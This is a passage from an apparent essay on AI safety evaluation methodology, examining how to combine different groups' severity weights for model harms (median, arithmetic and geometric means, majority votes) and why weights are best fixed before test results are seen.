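Brazier and colleagues make this point about a similar proposal in health economics to give officials two estimates of a treatment's value, one using patients' values and one using the public's. When the two estimates support different decisions, officials have to choose between them or combine them, with no basis in the estimates for doing either. They could then make inconsistent decisions that are hard to defend in court. Brazier and colleagues therefore prefer to agree on a single set of values.

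The same could happen with AI models. Two hospitals in the same health service could read identical tables and buy different models. This may be because their patients differ, or just because their managers noticed different columns. Nobody can tell which unless the managers write down their weights. A table of separate scores is valuable because it lets people apply their own weights, but anyone who uses it to make a decision that affects others should state their weights.

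### Combining different people's weights

Giving everyone a say doesn't settle the weight, because someone must choose how to combine the answers. Suppose three groups say that a severe harm is as bad as 5, 20 and 2,000 minor ones. Model A is safer than model B if the weight is above 50:

| Method | Combined weight | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 20 | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 675 | A |
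| Geometric mean (the cube root of the product) | about 58 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, with the severe harm as the unit | about 12 | B |
| Average of each group's division of 100 points | about 13 | B |

The fourth row uses the same opinions as the second but gives the severe harm weight 1. The first group's opinion that a severe harm is as bad as 5 minor ones becomes a weight of 1/5 for the minor harm. The arithmetic mean of the three groups' weights, 1/5, 1/20 and 1/2,000, is about 1/12. An evaluator who uses the arithmetic mean can therefore reverse the ranking just by changing which harm has weight 1. The median and the geometric mean don't have this defect.

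The arithmetic mean is also easy to manipulate. If the third group said 2 million instead of 2,000, the mean would rise to about 667,000, while the geometric mean would rise to about 585 and the median would stay at 20. Exaggeration can still change the result under the geometric mean, which favours A only if the third group's answer is above 1,250. A group that believed the weight should be 1,000 could make it favour A by saying 2,000.

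With one severity weight and an odd number of groups, using the median gives the same result as a majority vote on each pair of models. Two of the three groups have a weight below 50 and prefer B, so the median is also below 50 and ranks B higher. This makes the median easy to defend as democratic, but like a majority vote, it doesn't reflect how strongly each group feels, even if the third group consists of the people who would suffer nearly all of the severe harms.

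When there are several weights, using the median of each can rank models differently from a majority vote. Suppose three groups all give minor failures a weight of 1. The first group gives fraud a weight of 10 and privacy violations a weight of 1, the second does the reverse, and the third gives both a weight of 1. The median weight is then 1 for every type of failure. Suppose also that model X has one more fraud failure and one more privacy failure than model Y, while Y has five more minor failures. Under the median weights, X's extra failures total 2 and Y's total 5, so X ranks as safer. But under the weights of either of the first two groups, X's extra failures total 11 and Y's total 5, so a majority would rank Y as safer.

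Someone must also decide what counts as a group. If the group with a weight of 2,000 split into three organisations with the same opinion, the median would rise from 20 to 2,000. Counting people rather than groups prevents this, but it reduces the influence of small groups that face unusually large risks.

Groups can sometimes agree on a compromise model without agreeing on a weight. In the example with four models, the three groups would each pick a different model as the safest: C at a weight of 5, D at 20 and A at 2,000. But D comes first or second for every group, and it beats each of the other models in a majority vote. Publishing the ranking under each group's weights would show this, whereas a ranking based on the combined weight of 675 would only show A in first place.

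### Fixing the weights before seeing the results

Choosing the weights before the test makes it harder for anyone to pick weights that give a favourable ranking. Risk management normally follows this order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then identify and analyse the risks, and then compare the results with the criteria. Wu and colleagues instead chose NOHARM's weights by looking at how stable the rankings were, which required calculating the rankings first.

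The EU code only partly ensures this order. A company must confirm its safety policy, including its acceptance criteria, at least two weeks before it releases a model. By then it will normally have seen many of the test results, because it tests throughout development. The company can also revise the policy later, though it must record what it changed and why.

Explicit criteria still help because outsiders can see when a company weakens them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They also note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The possible fine gives companies some reason to keep their written commitments, but it may also encourage them to write vague ones.

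Committing to weights in advance doesn't help much if the person choosing them can predict the results. A developer knows roughly where its model is weak long before an official test, so it could choose favourable weights and then commit to them. An independent person should therefore set the weights in advance.

Committing to weights early is also awkward with swing weighting, because experts need to see the best and worst results before they can compare them. An organiser could show them the range of results on each harm without revealing which model got which result. Or the experts could compare fixed quantities, such as 1 self-harm failure and 10 insults, without seeing any results.

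Evaluators should still be able to change the weights, though. The first disability weight for deafness was far too low because of a poor description, and a strict rule against revision would have kept it. When evaluators find an error like that, they can correct the weight and publish the ranking under both the old and new weights, so readers can see which models gained from the change.
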